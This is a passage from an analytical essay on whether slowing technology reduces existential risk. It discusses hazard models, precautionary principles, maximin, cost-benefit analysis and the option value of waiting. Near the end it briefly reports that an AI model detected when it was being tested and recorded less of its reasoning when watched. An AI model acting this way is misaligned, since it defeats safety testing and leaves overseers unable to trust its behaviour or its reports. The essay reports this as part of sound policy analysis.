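So far all the danger has been state risk, which is why leaving dangerous states quickly helps. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model transition risk by making the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Leaving policy aside, the risk of crossing a given stretch of technology is then proportional to speed^(ζ−1).

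If ζ is 1, an experiment's risk doesn't depend on how many others run at the same time. Jones's models treat experiments this way, as rounds of Russian roulette, so running them sooner doesn't change the total risk, and only skipping them removes their risk. Bostrom makes the same assumption when he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. If ζ is above 1, faster progress adds risk because experiments are more dangerous when more of them run at once. If ζ is below 1, faster progress lowers the total risk.

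The real world has both kinds of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss this case in a new version of their paper, published in December 2025, in a passage reprinted by 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter. They argue that when crowding makes experiments more dangerous, there may be a best speed beyond which further acceleration raises total risk. But that speed is above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all", and they write in the paper's abstract that it "may easily be high".

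The speed that minimizes total risk may also be lower than today's, as an invented example shows. Suppose a stretch of technology takes a century to cross at today's speed, with a state hazard of 0.1% a year. The experiments along the way add another 0.4 to cumulative risk at that speed, and ζ is 2.

| Speed | State risk | Transition risk | Total | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
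| Double | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 43% |
| Today's | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 61% |
| Half | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 67% |
| A quarter | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 61% |

A best speed above zero is therefore an argument against a permanent standstill, but not against limiting the pace of progress. We can't tell whether the world is going too fast without knowing ζ and the size of the transition risk, and nobody has measured either.

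Good policy can make speed safer here too. Once society is sacrificing consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk in the model whenever ζ is below 1 + β/(γ−1), which is 5 for the values in the simulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against relying on this result because it assumes that one safety measure covers every experiment under way, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases might. Safety equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself does not get cheaper when more laboratories work at once.

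### The dispute over the time of perils

If the hazard never approaches zero, faster progress cannot bring a safe age sooner. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that nobody has given good grounds for expecting a safe age. People who think existential risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the danger will grow.

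Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad asks how far this would reduce the risk. If all countries acted as one, the governments of India and China would each care about less than seven times as many people as they do now, because each country already contains more than 15% of the world's people. For a country with 5% of the world's people, the increase would be twentyfold. Both increases are much smaller than a two-hundredfold fall in risk, from 20% a century to 0.1%.

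The length of the dangerous period matters just as much. Take a policy that cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18%. If risk stays high for two centuries and then drops to 0.1% a century, Thorstad's formula makes the policy worth 16 centuries of human life at its present value. If the high risk lasts ten centuries, the policy is worth 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, 0.1. Thorstad directs this argument at people who think that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important. The argument also weakens any case for acceleration or restraint that rests on reaching a long and safe future.

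Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but objects to the version Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. In that model, the risk comes from consumption, but most of the feared dangers, such as engineered pandemics and AI beyond human control, come from technology. Aschenbrenner's later model with Trammell largely answers this objection because technology itself raises the hazard in it.

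His other main objection still stands. The curve describes what a planner would do for the whole world, but no such planner exists. A country that pays for global safety bears the full cost and gets only part of the benefit, so countries spend too little. Politicians who face elections every few years have even less reason to protect the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could shrink or reverse their result, but reply that the failure would have to be severe and lasting. Underspending on a global good can easily be both, so the Kuznets curve is better evidence that a safe future is possible than that we are heading for one.

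None of this shows that slower progress would prevent catastrophe. If the hazard stays high whatever we do, catastrophe will eventually happen, and restraint can only postpone it. Thorstad also leaves open whether advanced AI might end the time of perils by managing the other dangers.

### Safety that takes calendar time

Some protection depends on the passing of years more than on wealth or the general level of technology. Governments need time to negotiate treaties, write laws and train inspectors. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this reverses their result. Technology multiplies the hazard by A, while safety measures that improve with the calendar divide it by (1+t)². If technology grows as A = (1+t)^k, the hazard is

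δ = (1+t)^(k−2).

Cumulative risk over all time is 1/(1−k) when k is below 1, and infinite otherwise. With k at 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology speeds up so that k is 1.5, catastrophe is certain. If technology stops, so that k is 0, cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival rises to 37%. Stopping is the safest of these paths because the safety measures keep improving without technological progress.

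Slower progress might not lower the total risk. In a long 2019 discussion of the first draft of Aschenbrenner's argument, titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant pointed out that safety depends on the effort people put into it, not the time available, so a poor and careless society could waste the extra years. Another participant relayed two reasons to think that AI safety in particular needs time. The computer engineer Wei Dai had argued that safe advanced AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that many people working at once can build an unsafe system more easily than a safe one, so haste hurts safety work more.

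The benefit of delay also depends on how widely a technology has spread. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, assume that a dangerous technology can become safe as people develop safeguards, but that this gets harder as the technology grows in scale. Under these assumptions, a year of delay gives more protection early on than after everyone has adopted the technology.

Early delay also adds little risk if the first systems are relatively harmless. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works through a scenario in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts at nearly everything in 18 months. At full speed, the cumulative risk of losing control is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.018 because the early systems carry little risk. Safety research during the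 pause cuts all later risk to 36% of what it would have been. The total falls to 0.51, or a 40% chance of catastrophe.

This is a worked example, not evidence that a pause would succeed. The 75% and the 40% are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured, so that the pause would produce the 40%. The example does show that whether a pause works depends on how the company uses its computing power. In Gan's scenario, if the company spent the year using all of it to serve customers, it would learn only half as fast as usual.

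In the basic model, a higher peak in the risk curve strengthens the case for acceleration, because humanity gains more by crossing it quickly. AI also prompts the objection, suggested in the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, that this case may fail if the peak is high enough. The objection holds only if speed raises the peak or if waiting would lower it, as it would in Gan's scenario.

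### How long a standstill has to last

Trammell and Aschenbrenner judge each path by the chance that humanity survives indefinitely. A standstill scores zero on this measure, whether the catastrophe comes after a century or a million years.

A standstill at today's hazard would be safer than continued growth for roughly the first three centuries, because in the simulation the hazard under growth climbs to nearly 0.2% a year before it falls. After that, growth is safer, since its cumulative risk never exceeds 0.43, while the standstill passes that figure after about 430 years. In slides for a 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that concern for the short term can motivate slower technology. People who care mainly about those now alive and their grandchildren could accept the model and still favor a standstill.

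Stopping could also be better in the long run if γ is below 1. In that case, no path leads to permanent survival, and growth may permanently raise the hazard. A society that stopped while its technology was still fairly safe might last much longer than one that kept growing.

People disagree about how safe a standstill would be. In the 2019 discussion, one participant started with Ord's estimate of about 19% for human-made risk over the coming century, removed AI and unforeseen dangers, reduced the share from engineered pandemics, and arrived at 0.3% to 4%. Another participant objected that most of the risk in Ord's estimate comes from inventions still to be made. If today's risk is only about 1% a century, mostly from existing weapons and similar dangers, halting growth might lower it to 0.8%.

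These estimates differ less than they appear to, since 0.8% lies inside the first range. A standstill would lower the risk only slightly compared with today, but greatly compared with a century in which the risk is 19%. At 0.8% a century, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 8,700 years. Whether that is long enough depends on how much of the possible future after that point one takes into account.

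### The post-growth case

Trammell and Aschenbrenner think growth gives societies the money for safety and the will to spend it. Post-growth economists, who think wealthy countries should stop pursuing GDP growth, see growth as a source of the danger. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that companies competing for profit and market share have reasons to build powerful systems quickly and spend less on safety. They also argue that greater efficiency does not relieve the pressure on the environment, because people produce and consume more when production becomes cheaper.

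O'Neill and colleagues want society to aim for enough instead of as much as possible. They propose caps on energy and materials, which could include limits on data centres or on computing power for AI. They would turn the main AI laboratories into non-profit bodies and favour AI tools over systems that act on their own. The restraint they propose is selective, since they want to keep technologies that meet people's needs.

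Their argument about incentives is stronger than their claim that an AI developed in a growth economy would learn to pursue endless growth at humanity's expense. They offer no evidence that AI systems acquire the goals of the economy in which companies train them. They also don't estimate how much their reforms would lower existential risk.

The two camps share a premise, however. O'Neill and colleagues hold that once people have met their needs, more income adds little to their wellbeing, and a γ above 1 in the Kuznets model means much the same thing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that a richer society will trade consumption for safety, while post-growth economists think it should stop trying to consume more.

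The hazard formula gives some support to the post-growth side. Suppose people froze consumption at today's level while technology kept growing by 2% a year, and put all the added capacity into safety. With the simulation's values, the hazard would immediately start falling by 2% a year. Cumulative risk would be about 0.001/0.02, or 0.05, and the chance of long-run survival would be about 95% instead of 65%. The planner in the simulation rejects this path because it gives up too much consumption, and voters might reject it too. But the example shows that limiting consumption and limiting technology are different policies, and in this model only a lasting halt to technology makes catastrophe certain.

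### Speeding up protection and slowing down danger

A society can develop some technologies faster than others. Bostrom's policy of differential technological development favours protective technologies over dangerous ones. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post, criticises the belief that freezing technology would keep society as it is, but leaves open whether to accelerate, stop, or adopt Bostrom's policy.

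The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than how fast they arrive. For example, a laboratory method might create a 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe until a defence appears 20 years later, which adds up to a risk of about 4%. If all research goes twice as fast, the gap shrinks to 10 years and the risk to about 2%. If researchers develop the defence 20 years earlier, or delay the method by 20 years, the gap disappears and so does the risk it added.

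Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, and they support measures that target a particular risk without slowing overall progress much. Society can also devote a larger share of its resources to safety without slowing growth, which the forum post on Aschenbrenner's work describes as "pulling the curve sideways".

The two kinds of technology are hard to tell apart. For example, a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Thorstad reports that Ord and others oppose research on deflection because they think mining and military uses would be more likely to send an asteroid towards us than the technology would be to save us from one. Thorstad uses this example to argue against the Kuznets argument, since money spent on safety can itself create risk.

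AI research is harder to sort into dangerous and protective work. Gan notes that a rule reserving computing power for safety research works only if outsiders can check that it is used that way. Some knowledge about safety may also come from the dangerous systems themselves. Gan assumes, for illustration, that half of what a company normally learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power and comes from sources such as watching its models in use. In that case, slowing the development of models would also slow some progress on safety.

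O'Neill and colleagues would draw the line between AI that acts on its own and AI that only helps people understand the world. That might reduce the risk of losing control of AI. It would do less to prevent misuse, because a system that speeds up biology can help someone design a vaccine or a pathogen.

Wastewater monitoring and food stockpiles are easier to decide on, since neither helps an attacker much and governments can pay for both without slowing any research. Choosing what to slow is harder, because research with many uses, including much of AI, can both protect people and endanger them.

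## The precautionary principle as a rule of choice

Governments often have to decide whether to slow a line of research before anyone knows how dangerous it is. Supporters of the precautionary principle want them to act on serious warnings without waiting for proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators often disregarded dangers such as asbestos until scientists had proved the link with disease, by which time it was too late to prevent severe damage. Waiting for proof would be even worse with extinction, since nobody would survive to act on it. But giving up a technology can also leave humanity exposed to other dangers, so a rule of caution has to account for those too.

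### Weak and strong versions

The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the principle, as Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain. The harm condition describes the damage that people fear. The knowledge condition sets how much evidence must connect an activity with that damage. The remedy is what people must do when both conditions hold. Different versions fill in these parts differently. One of those below, which the philosopher Daniel Steel considers, comes from Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*

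| Version | Harm | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement, 1998 | Any threat to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautionary measures |
| Steel's example | Catastrophe | A scientifically plausible mechanism | Phase out the activity or restrict it heavily |
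| Manson's "catastrophe principle" | Catastrophe | Bare possibility | Prevent it |

The Rio version is weak because it only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. A government that did nothing because a measure was unpopular would still comply with it. The Wingspread version, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote, requires action and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

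Turner and Hartzell object that even the Wingspread version leaves too much open. A "precautionary measure" could mean giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting its size or preparing to repair it afterwards. It is even harder to decide how much evidence of harm to require. If the slightest hint is enough, every activity counts as a threat. If regulators demand strong evidence, they can no longer use the principle where the science is unsettled, which is where they wanted to use it. Jonas's advice to heed prophecies of doom more than prophecies of bliss is also vague, since he didn't explain how much more.

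### Catastrophe on both sides

Manson mainly criticized the catastrophe principle, which requires people to prevent any catastrophe that is merely possible. He compared it with Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possibility of eternal punishment outweighs any drawback of believing. The usual reply is that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. If a mere possibility is enough to justify a choice, we have as much reason not to believe as to believe.

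Precautions could also lead to catastrophe. A ban on genetic engineering might prevent a deadly accident, or it might leave humanity without the one vaccine that could have saved it. The catastrophe principle would therefore require us both to impose the ban and not to impose it. This contradiction defeats any rule that applies whenever a catastrophe is merely possible, but few people defend such a rule. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that defenders of the precautionary principle generally require minimal plausibility, which one of them calls the "anti-paranoia requirement". David Resnik, for example, calls for reasonable measures against threats that are "plausible and serious". He judges plausibility by scientific arguments, such as whether similar things have happened before, rather than by numerical probability.

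The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a more stubborn problem, which is that going ahead and holding back often both carry plausible dangers. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, gives several examples. Research on new pathogens might help stop the next pandemic or cause it, and missile defences might make a nuclear war less deadly or help start one. In such cases, a rule against creating serious risks forbids both options. People who think the rule clearly favours restraint are counting only the dangers of the new technology.

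Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle (version 2)*, answers that this objection shows what a good version of the principle needs, not that no good version exists. He says we must scrutinise the status quo as strictly as the new activity and count what he calls the price of precaution, meaning its costs and the risks it creates. This is a fair answer, but it gives up the simplicity that made the principle attractive, because we then need some way of comparing the two sides.

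### Maximin under Gardiner's conditions

Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, so it needs no probabilities. As a general rule, it is far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option worth 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, with one worth 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first option, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if there is a 99% chance that the second option would be worth 15.

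The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limited maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

- Nobody knows the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely unreliable.
- The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- All the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

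Buying insurance, Gardiner's everyday example, fits his rule less well than it seems, because insurers know quite accurately how often houses burn down. People buy insurance because they would rather accept a small certain loss than risk a ruinous one, whether or not they know the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) makes the related argument that dislike of risk supports the precautionary principle better than dislike of unknown probabilities. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that Gardiner's rule captures our intuitions even about central environmental cases.

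Gardiner's conditions give a safe and comfortable society a convincing reason to refuse a dangerous experiment. Refusing would guarantee an acceptable future, and the society could do without the extra gains. Our own society has no such guarantee. If we could still go extinct after refusing, then refusing guarantees nothing better than extinction, and everyone cares about gains above that. The case then fails Gardiner's conditions, so his rule does not apply.

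A defender could dismiss the remaining danger as unrealistic. That is reasonable for natural extinction over the next few decades, because humanity's long survival shows that the risk is very low. The danger from existing nuclear and biological weapons is harder to dismiss.

### The proof that precaution is incoherent

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson proved that several formal versions of the principle contradict other standards of rational choice. In the version that Boyer-Kassem examines most closely, if two acts could lead to equally bad "fatal" outcomes, we should prefer the act less likely to do so, provided that the chances are not negligible and the difference between them is large enough. This seems like a rule every supporter of precaution would accept.

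Peterson combined it with three other requirements. The first is that we can rank all acts consistently. The second is that we never prefer an act to one that does at least as well in every circumstance. The third, his "Archimedean" condition, is that some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome can exactly offset worse prospects among the nonfatal ones.

A pair of gambles, adapted from Boyer-Kassem, shows where the trouble lies. Only the worst outcome is fatal.

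| Outcome | Chance in gamble A | Chance in gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 25% | 15% |
| +5 | 25% | 35% |
| −5 | 25% | 35% |
| −10 (fatal) | 25% | 15% |

Both gambles have an average value of zero. Someone who weighs all the outcomes may find that B's lower chance of death exactly makes up for its lower chance of the best result, and so be indifferent between the two. But the precautionary rule requires us to prefer B, which contradicts that indifference. Peterson concluded that the principle can guide what we believe but not which action we choose.

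Boyer-Kassem rejects the Archimedean condition. He argues that the point of the principle is that some outcomes are too bad for ordinary benefits to offset, so its supporters have no reason to accept a condition that assumes the opposite. He also objects that Peterson's rule compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. The rule would therefore rank an act with a 10% chance of one disaster as worse than an act with a 6% chance of each of five separate disasters, although the second act has a 30% chance of being fatal. Finally, he objects that the proof requires a list of possible outcomes, whereas the principle matters most when nobody can draw one up.

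Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that a contradiction still arises even if people cannot compare every pair of probabilities or rank every pair of options. His first theorem concerns a rule under which an act with a higher chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, and if two acts have the same chance, neither is ruled out. For example, two operations might each carry a 10% chance of death. The first has a 70% chance of full recovery and a 20% chance of partial recovery, while the second has those two chances reversed. A sensible patient would choose the first, but under the rule the second is also acceptable.

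Stewart concedes that a defender can escape this by letting ordinary benefits break ties. In his second theorem, he drops the troublesome part of the rule, weakens the Archimedean condition and still derives a contradiction. He answers the objection about unknown outcomes by allowing the list of outcomes to be rough and provisional, since he doubts that anyone could apply the principle with no idea of what might happen.

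The theorems do not make caution irrational, but its supporters must decide whether any ordinary benefit could justify an appreciable increase in the chance of catastrophe. Supporters who reject every such trade-off can be consistent, but they must give up any benefit, however large, for any appreciable cut in that chance. Bostrom's maxipok rule comes close to this position. Supporters who would accept some trade-offs need a rule that allows them, which rules out strict precaution.

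### Sunstein's and Steel's repairs

Sunstein still defended precaution against catastrophic harm in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). He argued that governments should pay for a margin of safety even when they cannot assign reliable probabilities to catastrophes, while considering the precautions' costs and the new risks they create. His principle works well for tracking asteroids or storing food, because these precautions are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It is less helpful for judging a ban that might leave humanity exposed to extinction, because officials would have to estimate whether the ban or what it prohibits is more dangerous.

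Steel requires precautions to be proportional, by which he means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that supports it does not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the consistent precautions.

Consistency offers a way out of paralysis. Suppose the knowledge condition is a scientifically plausible mechanism for catastrophe. If researchers have described such a mechanism for a new pathogen experiment, and nobody has described one for cancelling it, the principle supports cancellation without also opposing it. This depends on the evidence differing between the two courses. If both have plausible mechanisms for catastrophe, the principle opposes both, and we have to raise the standard of evidence until only one mechanism meets it. People could choose a standard that suits the policy they already favour, so they should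 agree on it before they see which policy it supports.

### The argument from ruin

*The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by the risk and probability writer Nassim Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and their co-authors, proposed reserving the principle for harm that is total and irreversible. It argued that weighing average gains against average losses makes sense only for people who can survive their losses. A gambler who faces a 1% chance of ruin in each round has only an even chance of lasting 69 rounds, however much each win pays.

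Taleb and his co-authors also separated harm that spreads through a whole system from harm that stays local. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk* gives the example of crossing a road, where we know the worst that can happen. Taleb's group applied the principle to genetically modified crops, which they thought could cause global harm, but not to small-scale nuclear power. LSE's *Risky Business* adds that greater uncertainty widens the scope for harm, so doubts about the science are a reason for more precaution.

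The argument is a good reason for a society not to make a habit of taking small chances of extinction. But living with existing dangers is also a repeated gamble, so a single dangerous step that made all later years safer could lower the total chance of ruin. The more uncertain those existing dangers are, the more harm doing nothing could cause. The argument therefore supports keeping the total chance of ruin as low as possible, which sometimes requires a new technology rather than restraint.

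### Risks that could absorb all effort

If extinction is bad enough to justify almost any precaution, it is hard to see where precaution should stop. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, starts from the fact that every decision involves incomplete knowledge. With an ordinary risk, a government eventually stops investigating because deciding matters more than slightly more certainty. With an existential risk, further certainty always seems to matter more, so the investigation could use up all available time and money. Steel's efficiency requirement does not prevent this, because it reduces the resources needed for a given level of precaution without setting the level.

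Munthe challenges people who worry about existential risk to explain why they do not also attend mass, in case hell exists. The mathematician Olle Häggström replies that many religions make incompatible demands, that the evidence for existential risks is better, and that he and others ask only for moderate effort. Munthe answers that resources spent on one existential risk are also unavailable for others. He adds that any minimum standard of evidence is arbitrary until we know how much effort a threat warrants, and that the call for moderation needs its own justification.

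Häggström's point about evidence is stronger than Munthe allows. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike, and we can use such estimates to compare risks without first fixing a minimum standard. Further effort also brings smaller returns. Astronomers have already found most asteroids wider than one kilometre, so finding the rest would remove much less danger. If survival has a very large but finite value, spending on each risk should stop at some point, though possibly far above today's level. Munthe's problem remains for anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad.

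Munthe suggests two ways to set a limit. The first is to rank the possible policies from using a technology at once to never using it, with more and more investigation in between. Investigation beyond the first "good enough" policy then becomes much harder to justify, though he admits that he hasn't fully worked out what makes a policy good enough. The second, which he prefers, is for governments to set end points and conditions for stopping in advance, because people are reluctant to begin projects without limits or to abandon those they have begun. A pause on a technology would then need a deadline or a test for lifting it. This makes precaution workable, but Munthe accepts that the choice of end point will be partly arbitrary.

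### Cost-benefit analysis as the rival rule

Cost-benefit analysis weighs dangers on both sides by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Phillips-Robins prefers it to the precautionary principle, even for extinction. He describes a drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of harming millions. A regulator who followed maximin would have to reject the drug.

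The usual objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. Phillips-Robins replies that officials cannot avoid them. Someone who takes the subway without worrying about terrorism is acting as if the chance of an attack were negligible, and a government that permits a technology is betting that its benefits exceed its harms. But this shows less than he claims. If a technology is worth having only when its risk is below 5%, permitting it shows that the government is acting as if the risk were below 5%. It does not show whether the government puts the risk at 4% or one in a million, or that it has good grounds for its judgement. The political theorist Jon Elster similarly argued that we could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on the number.

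Tiny probabilities cause a different problem. The judge Richard Posner estimated that human extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. At that price, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth $600 million, and removing even a one-in-a-billion chance is worth $600,000. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of creating a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. If extinction is bad enough, almost any such suggestion could justify a ban.

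Ignoring small probabilities is hard to justify. Most people would give up a certainty of saving one life for a 99.999% chance of saving a million. They would also accept a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people. If we repeat that step often enough, we end up preferring a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to the certainty of saving one life. As a practical response, Phillips-Robins proposes trusting extravagant estimates less. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may be plausible, but a claim that it will save billions suggests a mistake in the calculation, so we should assign lower probabilities to claims of larger benefits.

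Sometimes the expected-loss calculation gives no finite answer. Suppose that each disaster in an endless series is ten times as bad as the one before but only half as likely. Each adds five times as much to the expected loss as the last, so the total grows without limit. The economist Martin Weitzman proved that something similar can happen with climate change if extreme warming is not rare enough and people are averse enough to disaster. He called this the "dismal theorem". Taken literally, it implies that society should spend almost all its income on prevention.

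Scientists often cannot tell how rare the extremes are. Phillips-Robins cites an estimate that doubling carbon dioxide has a 5% chance of causing more than five degrees of warming. If the probabilities follow a normal bell curve, warming above about six degrees is very unlikely. If they have a "fat tail", in which extremes are more common, warming above ten degrees could have a more than 1% chance of happening. Analysts can avoid an infinite result by putting a finite value on extinction, but the result then depends heavily on that value. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to start with the numbers and also give a convincing argument in words.

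### A technology that might cause or prevent extinction

Suppose engineers could build a technology that has an unknown chance of causing extinction but might also prevent extinction from another source. Let extinction be worth 0, survival without the technology 90, and survival with it 100, because the technology would make life more pleasant.

| What is true of the world | Build | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
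| Neither the technology nor anything else is deadly | 100 | 90 |
| The technology is deadly | 0 | 90 |
| Another danger is deadly, and the technology would stop it | 100 | 0 |
| Another danger is deadly, and the technology would not stop it | 0 | 0 |

Maximin ranks the options equally, because the worst outcome of each is 0. If we break the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes, building wins by 100 to 90, but a decision about extinction then depends on the technology's everyday comforts. A related rule, minimax regret, picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between what we got and the best we could have had. The largest regret is 90 if we build and 100 if we refrain, so this rule also favours building, and would do so even if the technology were almost certain to be deadly.

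The precautionary rules do little better without more information. The catastrophe principle forbids both options. Gardiner's conditions are not met because neither option guarantees an acceptable outcome. The Wingspread version favours refraining because it puts the burden of proof on the builders, but it also requires examining the option of taking no action. Steel's test gives an answer only if there is good enough evidence of danger from one option and not from the other.

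With probabilities, the choice becomes clearer. Let p be the chance that the technology causes extinction and q the chance that the other danger does so if nobody builds it. Suppose also that the technology would halve q and that the two dangers are independent. The chances of survival are

(1 − p)(1 − q/2) if we build, and 1 − q if we refrain.

If q is 10%, building improves the chance of survival as long as p is below about 5.3%. This is the limit for someone who wants only to minimise the chance of extinction. Cost-benefit analysis also counts the everyday comforts, so it compares 100 × 0.95 × (1 − p) with 90 × 0.9 and favours building as long as p is below about 14.7%. Between the two limits, building passes the cost-benefit test even though it makes extinction more likely. Peterson's Archimedean condition permits accepting this extra risk in exchange for the comforts, but a strict supporter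 of precaution refuses to do so.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* supports a position in between, which gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. One simple way to do this is to square the chances of survival before multiplying them by the values, which lowers the limit on p from 14.7% to about 10%.

If experts can give only ranges of probabilities, we can apply maximin to the probabilities instead of the outcomes. Stewart lists this rule, called Γ-maximin, among the cautious ones. We work out the chance of survival for each option under the worst credible probabilities and choose the option with the higher chance. If p could be as high as 20% and q as high as 30%, the chance of survival could fall to 68% if we build and 70% if we refrain, so we refrain. If q could be as high as 40%, the figures are 64% and 60%, so we build. Unlike ordinary maximin,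 this rule gives an answer, but the answer depends on the upper ends of the ranges, which are often the hardest part to estimate.

Choosing between the options therefore requires a further premise. The least demanding is that one option is more likely than the other to end in extinction, because we can minimize that risk without knowing the exact probabilities. We may not be able to tell which option is riskier without more research, which is a reason to consider waiting as a third option.

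The premise could instead be moral. Someone who thinks causing extinction is worse than failing to prevent it could reject a technology without knowing whether using or rejecting it is safer. This argument is most persuasive when a private company would be imposing the danger on people who never agreed to it. It is less persuasive for a government responsible for protecting those people from every danger, because their deaths would be just as bad for them if they resulted from rejecting the technology.

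## Waiting in order to learn

A government that cannot tell whether building a technology is riskier than refusing it may be able to find out before it decides. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the chance to learn more matters for any decision that cannot be undone. For example, a company that leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it next year, but it can't get the valley back after flooding it. If people will know more next year about what the valley is worth, waiting has an extra value, called option value. A simple comparison of the costs and benefits of flooding misses this value because it treats the choice as now or never.

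Extinction is permanent, so the argument for waiting seems to fit it well. Unlike the precautionary principle, the argument needs no special rule for catastrophes, and it applies even to someone who only wants the best average outcome.

### A two-period example

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods if it is safe. If it is unsafe, it yields nothing and causes a single loss of 100 as soon as people adopt it. The chance that it is unsafe is 1.5%. Adopting it now is worth

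0.985 × 2 − 0.015 × 100 = 0.47.

This is positive, so a now-or-never comparison favours adoption. But suppose researchers can spend the first period on a test that shows for certain whether the technology is safe. Society then adopts it in the second period only if it passes, which is worth

0.985 × 1 ≈ 0.99.

Waiting gives up one period of benefits, worth 0.985 on average, to avoid an expected loss of 1.5.

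If p is the chance that the technology is unsafe, adopting now is worth 2 − 102p and waiting is worth 1 − p. Waiting is better when p is above 1/101 (about 1%), but adopting now still has a positive value until p reaches 2/102 (about 2%).

| Chance that it is unsafe | Adopt now | Wait for the test | Never adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.49 | 0.995 | 0 |
| 1.5% | 0.47 | 0.985 | 0 |
| 5% | −3.10 | 0.95 | 0 |

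Between 1% and 2%, the technology passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but society should still wait. Above 2%, waiting is better than a permanent ban because the technology will probably pass. Option value is therefore an argument against both a permanent ban and haste.

The longer a technology's benefits would last, the wider the range of risks at which adopting it now is worthwhile but waiting is better. If the benefits last for 50 periods, adopting now has a positive value until the chance of danger, p, reaches 33%, but waiting one period for the test is better whenever p is above 1%. A slower test needs a higher chance of danger to justify the wait. It is worth waiting up to about a period and a half for the result if p is 1.5%, and about eleven periods if p is 10%.

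### Tests that settle too little

Waiting has no option value if nobody learns anything from it. At 1.5%, society would then do better to adopt at once, because it would reach the second period knowing no more than before, with too little time left for the benefits to justify the risk.

Suppose an imperfect test always passes a safe technology but catches only some unsafe ones. If a technology has a 1.5% chance of being unsafe, the test must catch about 66% of unsafe technologies for waiting to be better than immediate adoption. If the chance is 5%, the test must catch about 81%, and if it catches fewer, society should refuse the technology.

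Testing of advanced AI may fall short of this standard. Rodriguez describes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* how OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. The company used the time to improve security and run more tests. In around half of the tests, the model could tell that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Despite the pause, the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it.

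The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving fears that the decisive answers about AI will come too late to use. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Someone who accepts both judgements has little reason to wait for a test. They have even less reason to go ahead without one, because in the two-period example, adopting a technology with a 50% chance of being unsafe is worth −49.

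Waiting can also have irreversible effects. People die before a new medicine reaches them, an existing hazard may cause a catastrophe before the results arrive, and a research field that loses its staff and funding may never recover.

### When expected knowledge justifies less caution

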